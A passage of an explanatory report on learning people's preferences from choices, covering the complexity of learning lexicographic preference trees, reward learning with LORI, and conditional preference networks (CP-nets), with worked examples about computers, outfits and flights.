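| Fixed | Conditional | 2ⁿ − 1 + log₂(n!) | 1,045 | 2ⁿ − 1 | fast |
| Conditional | Known | g(n) | 747 | at least 2ⁿ⁻² | fast |
| Conditional | Same everywhere | n + g(n) | 757 | at least 2ⁿ⁻² | NP-complete |
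| Conditional | Conditional | 2ⁿ − 1 + g(n) | 1,770 | 2ⁿ − 1 | fast |

When nothing is conditional, ten of the 32 questions for ten attributes reveal the preferred values, each by comparing two outcomes that differ in only one attribute. The rest reveal the order of importance. To find which of two attributes matters more, the learner can offer a choice between two outcomes that are identical except that one has the better value of the first attribute and the other has the better value of the second. Ordering the attributes this way takes 22 questions because it is the same task as sorting ten items.

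Conditional preferred values take many more questions to learn. The most important attribute has one preferred value, but the second may have two (one for each value of the first), the third may have four, and so on. For ten attributes, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 table entries. No entry can be inferred from the others, so the learner needs a question for each, plus 22 for the order of importance. When the order of importance is also conditional, the learner must find the next attribute separately on every branch, which takes g(n) questions in all. Even then, the learner needs 1,770 questions in total, far fewer than the 8,770 or so needed to rank 1,024 outcomes without any assumptions.

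### Random examples

The number of random comparisons a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the orders it is choosing among. Schmitt and Martignon prove that for unconditional lexicographic orders, this dimension equals the number of attributes, n. It is at least n because n comparisons that each vary only one attribute, a different one each time, can have any pattern of answers. It is at most n because each of these orders can be represented as a weighted sum with n weights, and by a standard result, comparisons based on such sums have a VC dimension of n.

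The VC dimension rises to 2ⁿ − 1 when each attribute's preferred value can depend on the values of all the more important attributes. For each table entry, we can choose a comparison that this entry alone decides. The entries can be filled in independently, so every pattern of answers to these 2ⁿ − 1 comparisons fits some tree. Unrestricted rankings of the 2ⁿ outcomes have the same VC dimension, so by this measure these conditional preferences are no easier to learn than arbitrary rankings.

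Conditional importance is nearly as hard to learn, even if the preferred values are known. If all but two of the n attributes are at the top of the tree, there are 2ⁿ⁻² branches, and each can have the last two attributes in either order. We can choose one comparison on each branch whose answer depends on that order, so these 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons can have any pattern of answers.

With twenty attributes and conditional preferred values, about 14.5 million random comparisons are enough for 95% accuracy, compared with about 1,200 for an unconditional order. Booth and colleagues call their result "rather negative" but do not think it makes learning hopeless in practice. They point out that decision trees, a standard machine learning tool, have a VC dimension of the same order of magnitude and work well. A learner can also limit how many attributes each preferred value depends on. If the limit is one,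 ten attributes need at most 19 table entries instead of 1,023.

Random comparisons also reveal much more about the most important attributes than about the least important ones. If every attribute has two equally common values and the order is fixed, the most important attribute decides half of all comparisons, the next a quarter, and the tenth only about one in a thousand. A learner can therefore predict most choices correctly while knowing almost nothing about the least important attributes.

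### When a consistent tree is hard to find

The greedy algorithm finds a tree that fits, if there is one, for five of the six classes. The exception is the class in which the order of importance is conditional but each attribute has one unknown preferred value that must hold on every branch. Booth and colleagues use four examples to show what goes wrong. The buyer prefers a yellow laptop with a writer to either a black or a yellow laptop with a reader. She also prefers a black desktop with a reader to a yellow one with a writer, and a black desktop with a writer to a yellow one with a reader.

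After splitting on type, the algorithm may put colour next for laptops, with yellow preferred, since this contradicts neither laptop example. But then it gets stuck on the desktop branch, because both desktop examples favour black and they disagree about the drive. There is a tree that fits, which puts the drive first for laptops, with the writer preferred. This decides both laptop examples, so black can be the preferred colour everywhere.

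Booth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. The hard part is choosing the preferred values. If the tree has a separate branch for each example, the learner can put any attribute at the top of that branch, so it can satisfy the example as long as the chosen outcome has the preferred value of at least one attribute on which the two outcomes differ. For instance, if someone chose a black desktop with a writer over a yellow one with a reader, then black must be the preferred colour or the writer must be the preferred drive. Every other example adds a condition of the same form. Deciding whether one set of preferred values can meet all these either-or conditions is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

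### Inconsistent choices

People make mistakes when they choose, and a single wrong answer can make the greedy algorithm report failure. The natural goal is then to find the tree that contradicts the fewest examples. Schmitt and Martignon proved that this problem is NP-complete for the simplest class, which has a fixed order of importance and known preferred values. Booth and colleagues extended the result to all six classes.

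Suppose each example compares two outcomes that differ in two attributes, with each outcome better on one of them. Each choice then shows which attribute matters more to the chooser. Finding the order of importance that contradicts the fewest choices is therefore the same problem as finding the ranking of items that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons, which is NP-hard. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, describe inferring a lexicographic rule as a generalisation of that ranking problem.

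Schmitt and Martignon also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a number of mistakes within any constant factor of the minimum, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. So although a modest number of examples carries enough information to learn an unconditional lexicographic order, finding that order may take too much computing.

Their paper also compares two simple methods. The first, take-the-best, is a rule psychologists use to model quick judgements, such as which of two German cities is larger. It ranks attributes by validity, which is the share of correct answers an attribute gives among the pairs it distinguishes. For example, having a football team in the national league would come before being a state capital if it had a higher validity. The second, a greedy method, recalculates each attribute's record after every step, using only the pairs that are still undecided.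 This matters because an attribute may give wrong answers only on pairs that a more important attribute has already decided. The greedy method always finds an order without mistakes if there is one, whereas take-the-best can miss it. If every order makes some mistakes, the number made by the greedy method may exceed the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

These are worst cases, and exact search is often practical when there are few attributes. The examples that a partial order leaves undecided depend on which attributes it contains, not on their sequence. Moussa and Liu (2019) use this fact in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* to avoid trying every order. Their algorithm finds the best sequence for each subset of attributes, using the results for smaller subsets. Twenty attributes have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders but only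 about a million subsets.

Moussa and Liu tested this algorithm on artificial choosers with ten attributes of five values each. They reversed 15% of the examples at random, including those used for testing, so even the true order would have scored only about 85%. The exact algorithm was the most accurate and the greedy method the least. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best of 100 candidate orders and keeps the improvements, came within one percentage point of the exact algorithm but took longer to run.

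The greedy method did better in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2016). With 250 training examples, its accuracy was within two percentage points of exact search on ten of twelve datasets. It sometimes predicted new examples better, because exact search fitted chance patterns in the training data. Liu and Truszczynski also learned many trees from small random samples and let them vote on each comparison, which was generally more accurate than a single tree. The models typically predicted more than 85% of new comparisons correctly. However, the comparisons came from standard classification datasets, on subjects such as wine and mushrooms, rather than from records of people's choices.

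### Choosing among models that fit

When there are few examples, many lexicographic orders usually fit all of them, and the greedy algorithm returns one more or less arbitrarily. In *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*, Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) propose taking a vote among these orders instead. They assume that the learner knows the preferred values and that some attributes may not matter to the chooser. In one of their examples, three observed choices leave 31 possible orders. For a further pair of outcomes, 20 of these orders rank the first outcome higher, 7 rank the second higher and 4 produce a tie. The vote therefore selects the first outcome, while a learner that picked one order at random would have a 7 in 31 chance of selecting the second.

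Listing all the orders takes too long when there are many attributes, so Yaman and colleagues let either a sample of orders or the attributes themselves vote. In the second method, all attributes start at rank 1. To predict a choice, the learner takes the highest-ranked attributes on which the two outcomes differ and counts how many favour each outcome. If the prediction is wrong or tied, it moves the attributes that favoured the wrong outcome down one rank. An attribute that matters to the chooser never falls below its true rank, so the number of mistakes is limited. With twenty attributes that all matter, the learner makes at most 190 mistakes. In experiments, both methods predicted choices more accurately than over half of the individual orders that fitted the data.

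A more cautious learner draws a conclusion only if every order that fits the examples supports it. To test whether the chooser must prefer A to B, it adds the opposite preference to the examples and runs the greedy algorithm. If no order fits them all, it concludes that the chooser prefers A.

Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, give the example of a traveller choosing between flights that differ in airline (KLM or LAN), time (day or night) and class (economy or business). She prefers a KLM day flight in economy to a KLM night flight in business, and finds the latter at least as good as a LAN day flight in economy. The airline must come first, with KLM preferred, because if time or class came first, one of these two preferences would be impossible. She therefore prefers every KLM flight to every LAN flight. She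 must also prefer a LAN day flight in economy to a LAN night flight in business, since whichever attribute comes second has to agree with her first preference.

The two answers settle more than half of the 28 pairs of flights, but only if her preference is lexicographic. Suppose instead that she gives a flight 5 points for flying by day, 4 for business class and 2 for KLM, and prefers the flight with the higher total. She would give the same two answers, because the three flights score 7, 6 and 5. But she would choose a LAN day flight in business, with 9 points, over a KLM night flight in economy, with 2. This kind of inference allows for uncertainty about which lexicographic order is right, but it assumes that one of them is.

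The inference also becomes much harder if attributes can be equally important. In *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024) study choosers who add up an option's scores on equally important attributes before looking at less important ones. For example, someone choosing a dessert might add up its fat and sugar, and compare calories only if two desserts tie. Wilson and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always decide whether such a chooser's preference follows from the examples, even if at most two attributes can be equally important. With a strict order of importance, the greedy check takes time proportional to the number of attributes times the number of examples.

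### Learning from sales records

Sales records contain no comparisons between items, so Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, look for the tree that ranks the sold items as high as possible on average. Suppose a shop has sold 100 computers, of which 90 were laptops, 70 had a disc writer and 60 were yellow. The learner takes the more common value of each attribute as the preferred one, then chooses the order of importance. A computer with the less common value of an attribute drops four places in the ranking if that attribute comes first, two if it comes second and one if it comes third. The best order therefore starts with the attribute for which the fewest computers have the less common value and ends with the one for which the most do, which here gives type, drive, colour.

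A program can learn this kind of order by counting buyers' choices, however inconsistent the buyers are. By contrast, minimising mistakes on comparisons is NP-complete for the same kind of order. Fargier and colleagues later extend the counting method to attributes with more than two values, and they conjecture that the problem is NP-hard for LP-trees in general. What dealers stock can distort both the order of importance and the preferred values that the program learns. If most cars come with a feature as standard, the program will treat it as very important to buyers, even if they hardly care about it.

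Fargier and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of sales needed to learn an order of this kind. For n attributes with at most d values each, it is enough to have

(ln d + ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) × d²(d + 1)² / (2ε²)

sales, where δ is the accepted probability of failure and ε is the accepted loss. The loss is the average number of places by which the learned order ranks sold items too low, divided by the number of possible outcomes. For twenty two-valued attributes, with both δ and ε at 5%, the formula gives about 48,500 sales. Doubling the number of attributes adds only about 10%, because n appears inside a logarithm. The number of values matters far more, and with five per attribute the figure is about 1.4 million. For trees with several branches, the bound also grows with the square of the number of branches. And a loss of 5% is not as small as it sounds, since among a million possible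 cars it allows the sold ones to rank about 52,000 places too low on average.

The 2018 paper tests the method on 27,088 sales of one type of Renault car with 48 attributes. The learner went through each car's attributes in random order and recommended a value for each, given the values the buyer had already chosen. The recommendation matched what the buyer bought 78.2% of the time when the learner used a single tree with one attribute per node. Accuracy rose to 88.0% when the learner first sorted the sales into three groups of similar cars, learned a tree for each group and allowed up to three attributes per node. The improvement suggests that the buyers did not all share one lexicographic preference.

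### Lexicographically ordered rewards

The methods above start from a list of attributes, and most of them treat any difference between two values as decisive. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its method, LORI, uses comparisons to learn several reward functions and their order of importance. Each reward function has a threshold, and a lower-ranked function matters only if the difference on every higher-ranked one is too small to count.

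The choices are also random. On reward function r with threshold ε, the probability that A counts as significantly better than B is

1 / (1 + e^−α(r(A) − r(B) − ε)),

where a larger α means less noise. The probability that B counts as significantly better has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With two reward functions, the chooser picks A if A is significantly better on the first, or if they tie on the first and A is significantly better on the second. With only one reward function and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With two, the model can also represent circular choices like those of the laptop buyer who ignores differences of less than an hour, which a single reward function cannot.

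Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. Chemotherapy shrinks the tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted first to keep the average count above a threshold and only then to make the tumour as small as possible. After training on 1,000 of their comparisons between courses of treatment, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new ones, compared with 89.1% for a similar method with a single reward function. The researchers then used the learned rewards to train treatment policies. The experts preferred the results of LORI's policy to those of the simulated clinicians 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible one. LORI had an advantage in this test because the experts' answers came from a model of the kind it fits. The results also varied considerably across the five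 runs.

The second test used real data on liver transplants in the United States in 2019, with about 4,000 patients and nearly as many organs. Each time a patient received an organ, the researchers counted it as a preference for that patient over everyone else on the waiting list. They described patients by need, based on how long each would survive without a transplant, and by benefit, the number of extra days a transplant would give them. The single-reward method found a constant trade-off, in which one day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. LORI found a rule that put need first, in which benefit mattered only when two patients' needs differed by less than about 65 days.

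The two models would give different advice when one patient is much less ill than another but would gain many more years from the organ. Hüyük and colleagues consider LORI's model consistent with US organ allocation. The system offers each organ to patients according to how ill they are, and clinicians may then decline it to wait for one that would benefit their patient more. The lexicographic order that LORI found may therefore describe the sequence of steps in this procedure rather than the priorities of anyone involved.

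## How can preferences that depend on circumstances be written down?

A lexicographic preference needs an order of importance among the attributes, but people can often say what they prefer without having such an order. A woman choosing an outfit may know that she wants a red shirt when her jacket and trousers match, without ever having considered whether the jacket matters more than the trousers. A conditional preference network (CP-net) records statements like hers and leaves undecided any comparison that does not follow from them.

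### All else being equal

The philosophers Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright began to analyse such statements in the 1950s and 1960s, as Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues recount in *CP-nets* (2011). In von Wright's logic of preference, preferring one state of affairs to another means preferring it when everything else stays the same. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later gave the example of telling his wife, while they were choosing furniture, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square one of about the same height, wood and price, not that any round table, however ugly or expensive, is better than any square one.

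A swap is a pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. A ceteris paribus preference for one value over another directly ranks only swaps. For the car with twenty two-valued attributes, about 10.5 million pairs are swaps, or one in every 52,000. But people can compare outcomes meaningfully if they differ in very few attributes, as Koriche and Zanuttini note in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2010). Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles likewise use only swaps in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), when they study how to learn a network from a chooser's answers.

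A CP-net consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has a node for each attribute and an arrow from attribute X to attribute Y if the chooser's preference among Y's values depends on the value of X. X is then called a parent of Y. Each attribute has a conditional preference table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Each row ranks the attribute's own values, all else being equal. If an attribute has no parents, its table has a single row.

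If the graph has no cycles and no attribute of the car has more than two parents, 75 rows are enough to decide all 10.5 million swaps. But each additional two-valued parent doubles the number of rows in an attribute's table. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) gives an example in which the chooser wants one value of an attribute if all the other attributes have their preferred values, and the opposite value otherwise. That preference can be stated in one sentence, but with ten other attributes its table has 1,024 rows.

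### The evening dress

Koriche and Zanuttini adapt an example from Boutilier and colleagues. Susan works late and has a household robot that picks her clothes for evening ceremonies. She cares only about the colours of her jacket, trousers and shirt. A red shirt adds a touch of colour when the jacket and trousers match, but a white one looks more sober when they don't. Her CP-net has arrows from the jacket and the trousers to the shirt, and six rules:

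1. She prefers a black jacket to a white one.
2. She prefers black trousers to white ones.
3. With a black jacket and black trousers, she prefers a red shirt to a white one.
4. With a white jacket and white trousers, she prefers a red shirt to a white one.
5. With a black jacket and white trousers, she prefers a white shirt to a red one.
6. With a white jacket and black trousers, she prefers a white shirt to a red one.

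To find the best outfit, the robot goes through the graph from parents to children and gives each attribute its preferred value. It picks the black jacket, then the black trousers, and then, by rule 3, the red shirt. This must be the best outfit, because the same three steps turn any other outfit into this one without making it worse at any step.

The sweep also works if some values are already fixed. If the black jacket is in the wash, the robot starts from the white one and adds black trousers and a white shirt. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses the same method to display medical records. A physician specifies how to show each item depending on how the others are shown. For example, the X-ray should appear with its regions marked if the CT scan is hidden. When a reader zooms in on the CT scan, the program fixes that choice and sweeps through the rest again.

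Comparing two given outfits is harder. An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Outcome A dominates outcome B if a chain of improving flips leads from B to A. For example, Susan's rules imply that she prefers a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt, although no single rule compares these outfits. Rule 6 changes the worse outfit's shirt from red to white, and rule 1 then changes its jacket from white to black.

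The order of the flips matters. Changing the jacket first gives a black jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. This is the best outfit, so no flip can improve it and the chain never reaches its target. A program searching for a chain may therefore run into dead ends and have to go back.

### What the rules leave open and what they imply

Chains of flips determine which outfit is better in 24 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other four pairs, one outfit has a black jacket with white trousers and the other has a white jacket with black trousers. For example, Susan's rules do not rank a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt against a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. A chain from the first to the second would have to change the trousers from black to white, and a chain in the other direction would have to change the jacket from black to white. Neither change is ever an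 improvement. Six complete rankings agree with all her rules, and some place the first outfit higher while others place the second higher.

Under these rules, a parent also takes priority over its child, though Susan never said so. With a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, the shirt is wrong by rule 3. Changing the jacket to white would make the shirt right by rule 6 but break rule 1. The two outfits differ only in the jacket, so rule 1 decides between them and Susan must prefer the black jacket with the wrong shirt. If she cares more about the shirt than the jacket, rule 1 is false as a ceteris paribus statement, even though "I prefer black jackets" sounds like a fair description of her taste. Someone who builds a CP-net from casual remarks can therefore easily attribute priorities to her that she doesn't have.

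This priority does not always settle whether violating one preference high in the graph is worse than violating two below it. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. He wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, with white wine if the soup is fish and red if it is vegetable. His rules do not rank a fish dinner with vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the main-course preference, against a meat dinner with vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the other two.

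### Cycles and ties

A CP-net is consistent if no outcome dominates itself. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every network without cycles is consistent by constructing a ranking that agrees with it. They take an attribute with no parents, rank all outcomes that have its preferred value above the rest, and repeat within each group using the remaining attributes. The result is the ranking of an LP-tree.

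A network with a cycle may have no ranking that fits all its preferences. For example, someone may want trousers that match his jacket but a jacket that contrasts with his trousers. If both are black, a white jacket is an improvement. White trousers then improve the match, a black jacket restores the contrast, and black trousers improve the match again, so four improvements return him to the original outfit.

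Other cycles are harmless. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. Each attribute is a parent of the other, but no chain of improvements returns to its starting point. No acyclic network represents the same preferences, so Goldsmith and colleagues argue that acyclic networks are too limited even for some simple cases. Boutilier and colleagues had found it hard to think of sensible cyclic networks, because a cycle implies that all the attributes in it are equally important. They also suggested merging such attributes into one, which here would have four values, one for each combination of wine and food. Merging works for two attributes but becomes unwieldy for many.

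Ties can cause contradictions even when the graph has no cycle. Suppose someone doesn't care about the colour of his jacket but wants his trousers to match it, so the jacket is a parent of the trousers in the graph. He prefers a black jacket with black trousers to a black jacket with white trousers. Since he doesn't care about the jacket, the second outfit is as good as a white jacket with white trousers, which he prefers to a white jacket with black trousers. But this last outfit differs from the first only in the jacket, so it must be as good as the first, which makes the first outfit better than itself. What he says makes sense in ordinary speech, but it is inconsistent if "I don't care about the jacket" means that changing the jacket makes no difference whatever the trousers.

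### How much computing the questions take

In any acyclic network, sweeping finds the best outcome in time proportional to the number of attributes. How hard it is to decide whether one outcome dominates another depends on the graph's shape. For two-valued attributes, Boutilier and colleagues established the first three results in this table, and Goldsmith and colleagues established the last.

| Graph | Deciding dominance |
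|---|---|
| Tree, in which each attribute has at most one parent | time grows with the square of the number of attributes |
| No loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored, and a limited number of parents | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Goldsmith and colleagues prove their result by translating planning problems into CP-nets. Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, where each action is possible only under certain conditions. An improving flip is like one of these actions because it is possible only when the parents have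 the right values. Checking whether a network is consistent is equally hard.

When the network is a tree, the program can always flip the lowest attribute that it can still improve, leaving alone any at the bottom that already have their target values. It never has to go back and try a different flip, but the chain of flips may be long because a parent may have to change repeatedly to allow changes further down. Boutilier and colleagues construct a network of 21 attributes in a single line for which the only chain between two outcomes has 121 flips.

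Many applications don't need to decide dominance. A shop that lists products for a customer only has to avoid placing a product below one it dominates. Boutilier and colleagues show that a program can always produce such a list quickly if the network is acyclic. Some of the ordering will be arbitrary, since the customer's rules may not rank two neighbouring products.

### CP-nets compared with LP-trees

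The computer buyer from the start of this report has a complete ranking that an LP-tree represents exactly. A CP-net can record her preferences about swaps in four rows: laptop over desktop, yellow over black for laptops, black over yellow for desktops, and writer over reader. These rows correctly settle 22 of her 28 pairs but leave six undecided, though she has a preference in each. For example, the CP-net cannot record that she prefers a yellow laptop with a reader to a black laptop with a writer.

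Fargier and Mengin use two attributes to explain why rules about one attribute at a time cannot express how a buyer trades one attribute against another. Suppose she always prefers laptops to desktops and yellow to black, but would take a black laptop over a yellow desktop. Any chain of flips from the yellow desktop to the black laptop must include one that replaces yellow with black, which she never considers an improvement.

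LP-trees have the opposite limitation. A tree with one attribute at each node must put some attribute first, so it cannot represent Susan's rules without ranking pairs of outcomes that she left unranked. If a node may contain several attributes, an LP-tree can represent any preference relation, but someone may have to rank a great many combinations of values. Comparing two outcomes is easy with any LP-tree but can be hard with a CP-net.

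This difference affects how to interpret a learned model. A complete LP-tree ranks every pair, whether or not the chooser has a preference. When a CP-net leaves a pair unranked, the chooser may be undecided, as Susan is, or have a clear preference that the network can't express.

### Adding importance and numbers

Susan's undecided pairs become a practical problem when the best outfit is unavailable. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) gives an example in which the only clean jackets and trousers are a black jacket and white trousers in velvet, and a white jacket and black trousers in silk, and velvet can't be mixed with silk. Tradeoff-enhanced CP-nets, or TCP-nets, let the chooser add that one attribute is more important than another, all else being equal. If the jacket is more important than the trousers, the velvet suit, which has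 the black jacket, is preferred for any given shirt.

That statement settles three of Susan's four open pairs. In the remaining pair, one outfit is a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the other is a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. These outfits differ in all three attributes, and the statement directly compares only outfits with the same shirt.

Importance can also be conditional, as when a traveller cares more about business class than about a stop-over on one airline's day flights, but not on another's. Adding three importance statements to the four rows of the computer buyer's CP-net is enough to recover her entire ranking: type is more important than the drive, colour is more important than the drive for laptops, and the drive is more important than colour for desktops. But "more important" is a strong claim when attributes have many values, because the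 smallest improvement in the more important attribute must outweigh the largest loss in the other. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that a traveller might accept a worse airline for a better departure time only if the airline is not much worse.

Numerical scores allow such compromises. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) divides a utility function into parts that add up, while the arrows keep their ceteris paribus meaning. Susan's outfit might get 4 points for a black jacket, 2 for black trousers and 1 for a shirt that follows her rules. A program can then compare any two outfits by adding up their points, without searching for a chain of flips. The points must give parents priority over children. If the right shirt were worth 3 points, a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt would score 7, and changing the trousers to black would lower the score to 6, contrary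 to rule 2.

*Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) uses the structure of a TCP-net to find a numerical function that agrees with a person's stated preferences, so the person doesn't have to supply numbers. However, many functions usually agree with the same statements, and each also ranks or ties pairs the person never compared. Those rankings and ties may come from the choice of function rather than from anything the person said.

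In all these networks, the arrows describe whatever dependencies the chooser's preferences have. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes deriving some of these dependencies from cause and effect instead. Under this condition, once someone accounts for a thing's direct effects, its value should not depend on anything else, except possibly its causes. For example, a risk factor for side effects matters to a doctor deciding whether to give a patient an antibiotic. But if the doctor already knows whether the drug will relieve the symptoms and whether it will cause an adverse reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving it.

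Vassend's condition describes how preferences should be, so a person's actual choices may violate it. It also depends on knowing the relevant effects. For example, someone may value orange juice independently of her medication until she learns that taking the two together makes her ill. She then has to add the illness to the graph and revise the values connected with it, but she can keep the rest.

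## Can conditional preferences be learned from choices that are merely observed?

A shop that wants to learn a customer's CP-net often can't question her and has only a record of what she chose. It has to work out both the arrows and the tables from that record. The number of choices it needs depends mainly on how many parents each attribute may have.

### How much data a network needs

Suppose that every attribute has two values and the graph has no cycles. Each row of a CP-net's tables can put either value first, and it alone decides some swap, as with the table entries of an LP-tree. The VC dimension is therefore at least the largest number of rows that a network can have.

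Alanazi and colleagues work out this number. We can list the attributes of an acyclic network so that parents come before their children. If each attribute may have up to k parents, the first attribute has one row, the second has up to two, and the third has up to four. The maximum keeps doubling until it reaches 2ᵏ, then stays there for the remaining attributes.

| Parents allowed | VC dimension for n attributes | For n = 10 |
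|---|---|---|
| None | n | 10 |
| At most k | at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1 | at least 35 for k = 2 |
| Any number | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |

If each variable can have any number of parents, acyclic networks have the same VC dimension as arbitrary rankings, as LP-trees with conditional preferred values did. It can't be higher, because every acyclic network is consistent with at least one ranking.

The figure for two parents is only a lower bound, because the learner also chooses which attributes are the parents. But this choice adds little flexibility. With ten attributes, each attribute has 380 possible combinations of parents and table, so there are at most 380¹⁰ networks. A class of K models has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K, which is about 85 here.

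The counting argument from the start of this report then shows that about 1,250 random swaps are enough to predict 95% of swaps with 95% confidence, if the chooser makes no mistakes. Without a limit on parents, the same argument gives about 14,500. Ten attributes have only 5,120 possible swaps, so a learner that drew 14,500 at random would have seen about 94% of them.

These figures apply only to swaps. Alanazi and colleagues consider only swaps, partly because the preferences over swaps determine the whole network, and partly because a program can easily check those preferences against the tables. But ordinary choices are rarely swaps. With ten attributes, only about one random pair in 102 is a swap, so a record of random comparisons would need about 128,000 of them to contain 1,250 swaps.

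### A chooser who always picks something

The learner therefore has to use pairs that differ in several attributes. Lang and Mengin, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences* (2009), study this problem for the simplest networks, which have no arrows. In one of their examples, a traveller makes three choices:

1. a KLM night flight to Heathrow over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick
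2. an Aeroflot night flight to Heathrow over a KLM day flight to Heathrow
3. a KLM day flight to Heathrow over a KLM night flight to Heathrow

Choice 3 is a swap and shows that she prefers day flights. In choice 2 she accepted a night flight, so she must prefer Aeroflot, because otherwise the KLM flight would have been better in both respects. In choice 1 she accepted both KLM and a night flight, so she must prefer Heathrow. So only one network without arrows fits all three choices.

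However, this network implies only choice 3. In the other two, the traveller gave up something she wanted to get something else, and no chain of improving flips leads from the rejected flight to the chosen one. If the learner must find a network that has no arrows and implies every choice, it will report failure, even though her choices are sensible.

This happens because the network only partially orders the outcomes, while the traveller picks a flight every time. The mismatch grows quickly with the number of attributes. A network without arrows implies a choice between two outcomes only if one is better on every attribute where they differ. With three two-valued attributes, it ranks 19 of the 28 pairs (68%). With ten attributes it ranks 11% of pairs, and with twenty only 0.6%.

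Lang and Mengin therefore consider two looser kinds of fit. A network is strongly compatible with a set of choices if a single complete ranking agrees with the network and with all the choices. It is weakly compatible if, for each choice, some ranking agrees with the network and with that choice, though the ranking may differ from choice to choice. Weak compatibility allows for people who change their minds, such as someone who picks a fine dinner over $50 one day and the $50 the next, but always prefers a dinner to no dinner and $50 to nothing.

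A learner can easily check whether some network without arrows implies all the choices. Each choice fixes the preferred value of every attribute on which the outcomes differ, so the learner only has to look for conflicts. But Lang and Mengin prove that finding a weakly or strongly compatible network is NP-complete. For weak compatibility, the traveller's choice 1 means that she prefers KLM, or night flights, or Heathrow. Every choice adds an either-or condition of this kind, and meeting them all at once is the satisfiability problem, which also made one class of LP-trees hard to learn. A fast method exists if the outcomes never differ in more than two attributes. If no network fits, however, finding the one that contradicts the fewest choices is NP-hard even with that two-attribute limit.

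Each choice also provides little information under the looser kinds of fit. If two outcomes differ in ten attributes, weak compatibility rules out only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of preferred values for those attributes, whereas a swap rules out half of the possible networks without arrows.

### Learning from transparent examples

Suppose the traveller later picks a night flight over a day flight, both to Gatwick with Aeroflot. No network without arrows fits all four choices, so the learner has to consider that her preferred time may depend on the airline.

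Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, prove that when the data are pairwise comparisons, learning networks with arrows is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, fitting a network to examples is NP-hard even if no attribute has more than two parents and the outcomes in each example differ in at most two attributes.

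Learning becomes tractable if all the examples are what Dimopoulos and colleagues call transparent. An example is transparent, roughly, if the chosen outcome has the better value of every attribute on which the two outcomes differ, according to a table row that applies to at least one of them. Susan's preference for a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt over a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt is transparent. The black jacket is better whatever she wears with it. The white shirt is better according to the row for a white jacket and black trousers, which applies to the rejected outfit.

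A learner without Susan's tables can infer from this choice that she prefers a white shirt in at least one of two rows. Conditions with only two alternatives are easy to satisfy together, unlike the longer ones in Lang and Mengin's problem. Swaps are always transparent, because the changed attribute's parents have the same values in both outcomes, so the same row applies to both.

Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm builds the network one attribute at a time, much as the greedy algorithm builds a lexicographic order. For each remaining attribute, it tries sets of parents from among the attributes already in the network, starting with no parents. It accepts a set if some table with those parents accounts for all the examples, and it reports failure if it can't add any of the remaining attributes. If the number of parents is limited, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the resulting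 network is probably approximately correct for further transparent examples.

Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017) add in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* that the algorithm succeeds whenever a tree-shaped network of two-valued attributes implies all the examples, whether or not the examples are transparent. For other kinds of network, it can fail even when one of them implies all the examples.

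These guarantees are hard to apply to a record of ordinary choices. Whether an example is transparent depends on the chooser's network, which the learner has yet to infer. The learner can identify swaps, but not which of the other choices are safe to use.

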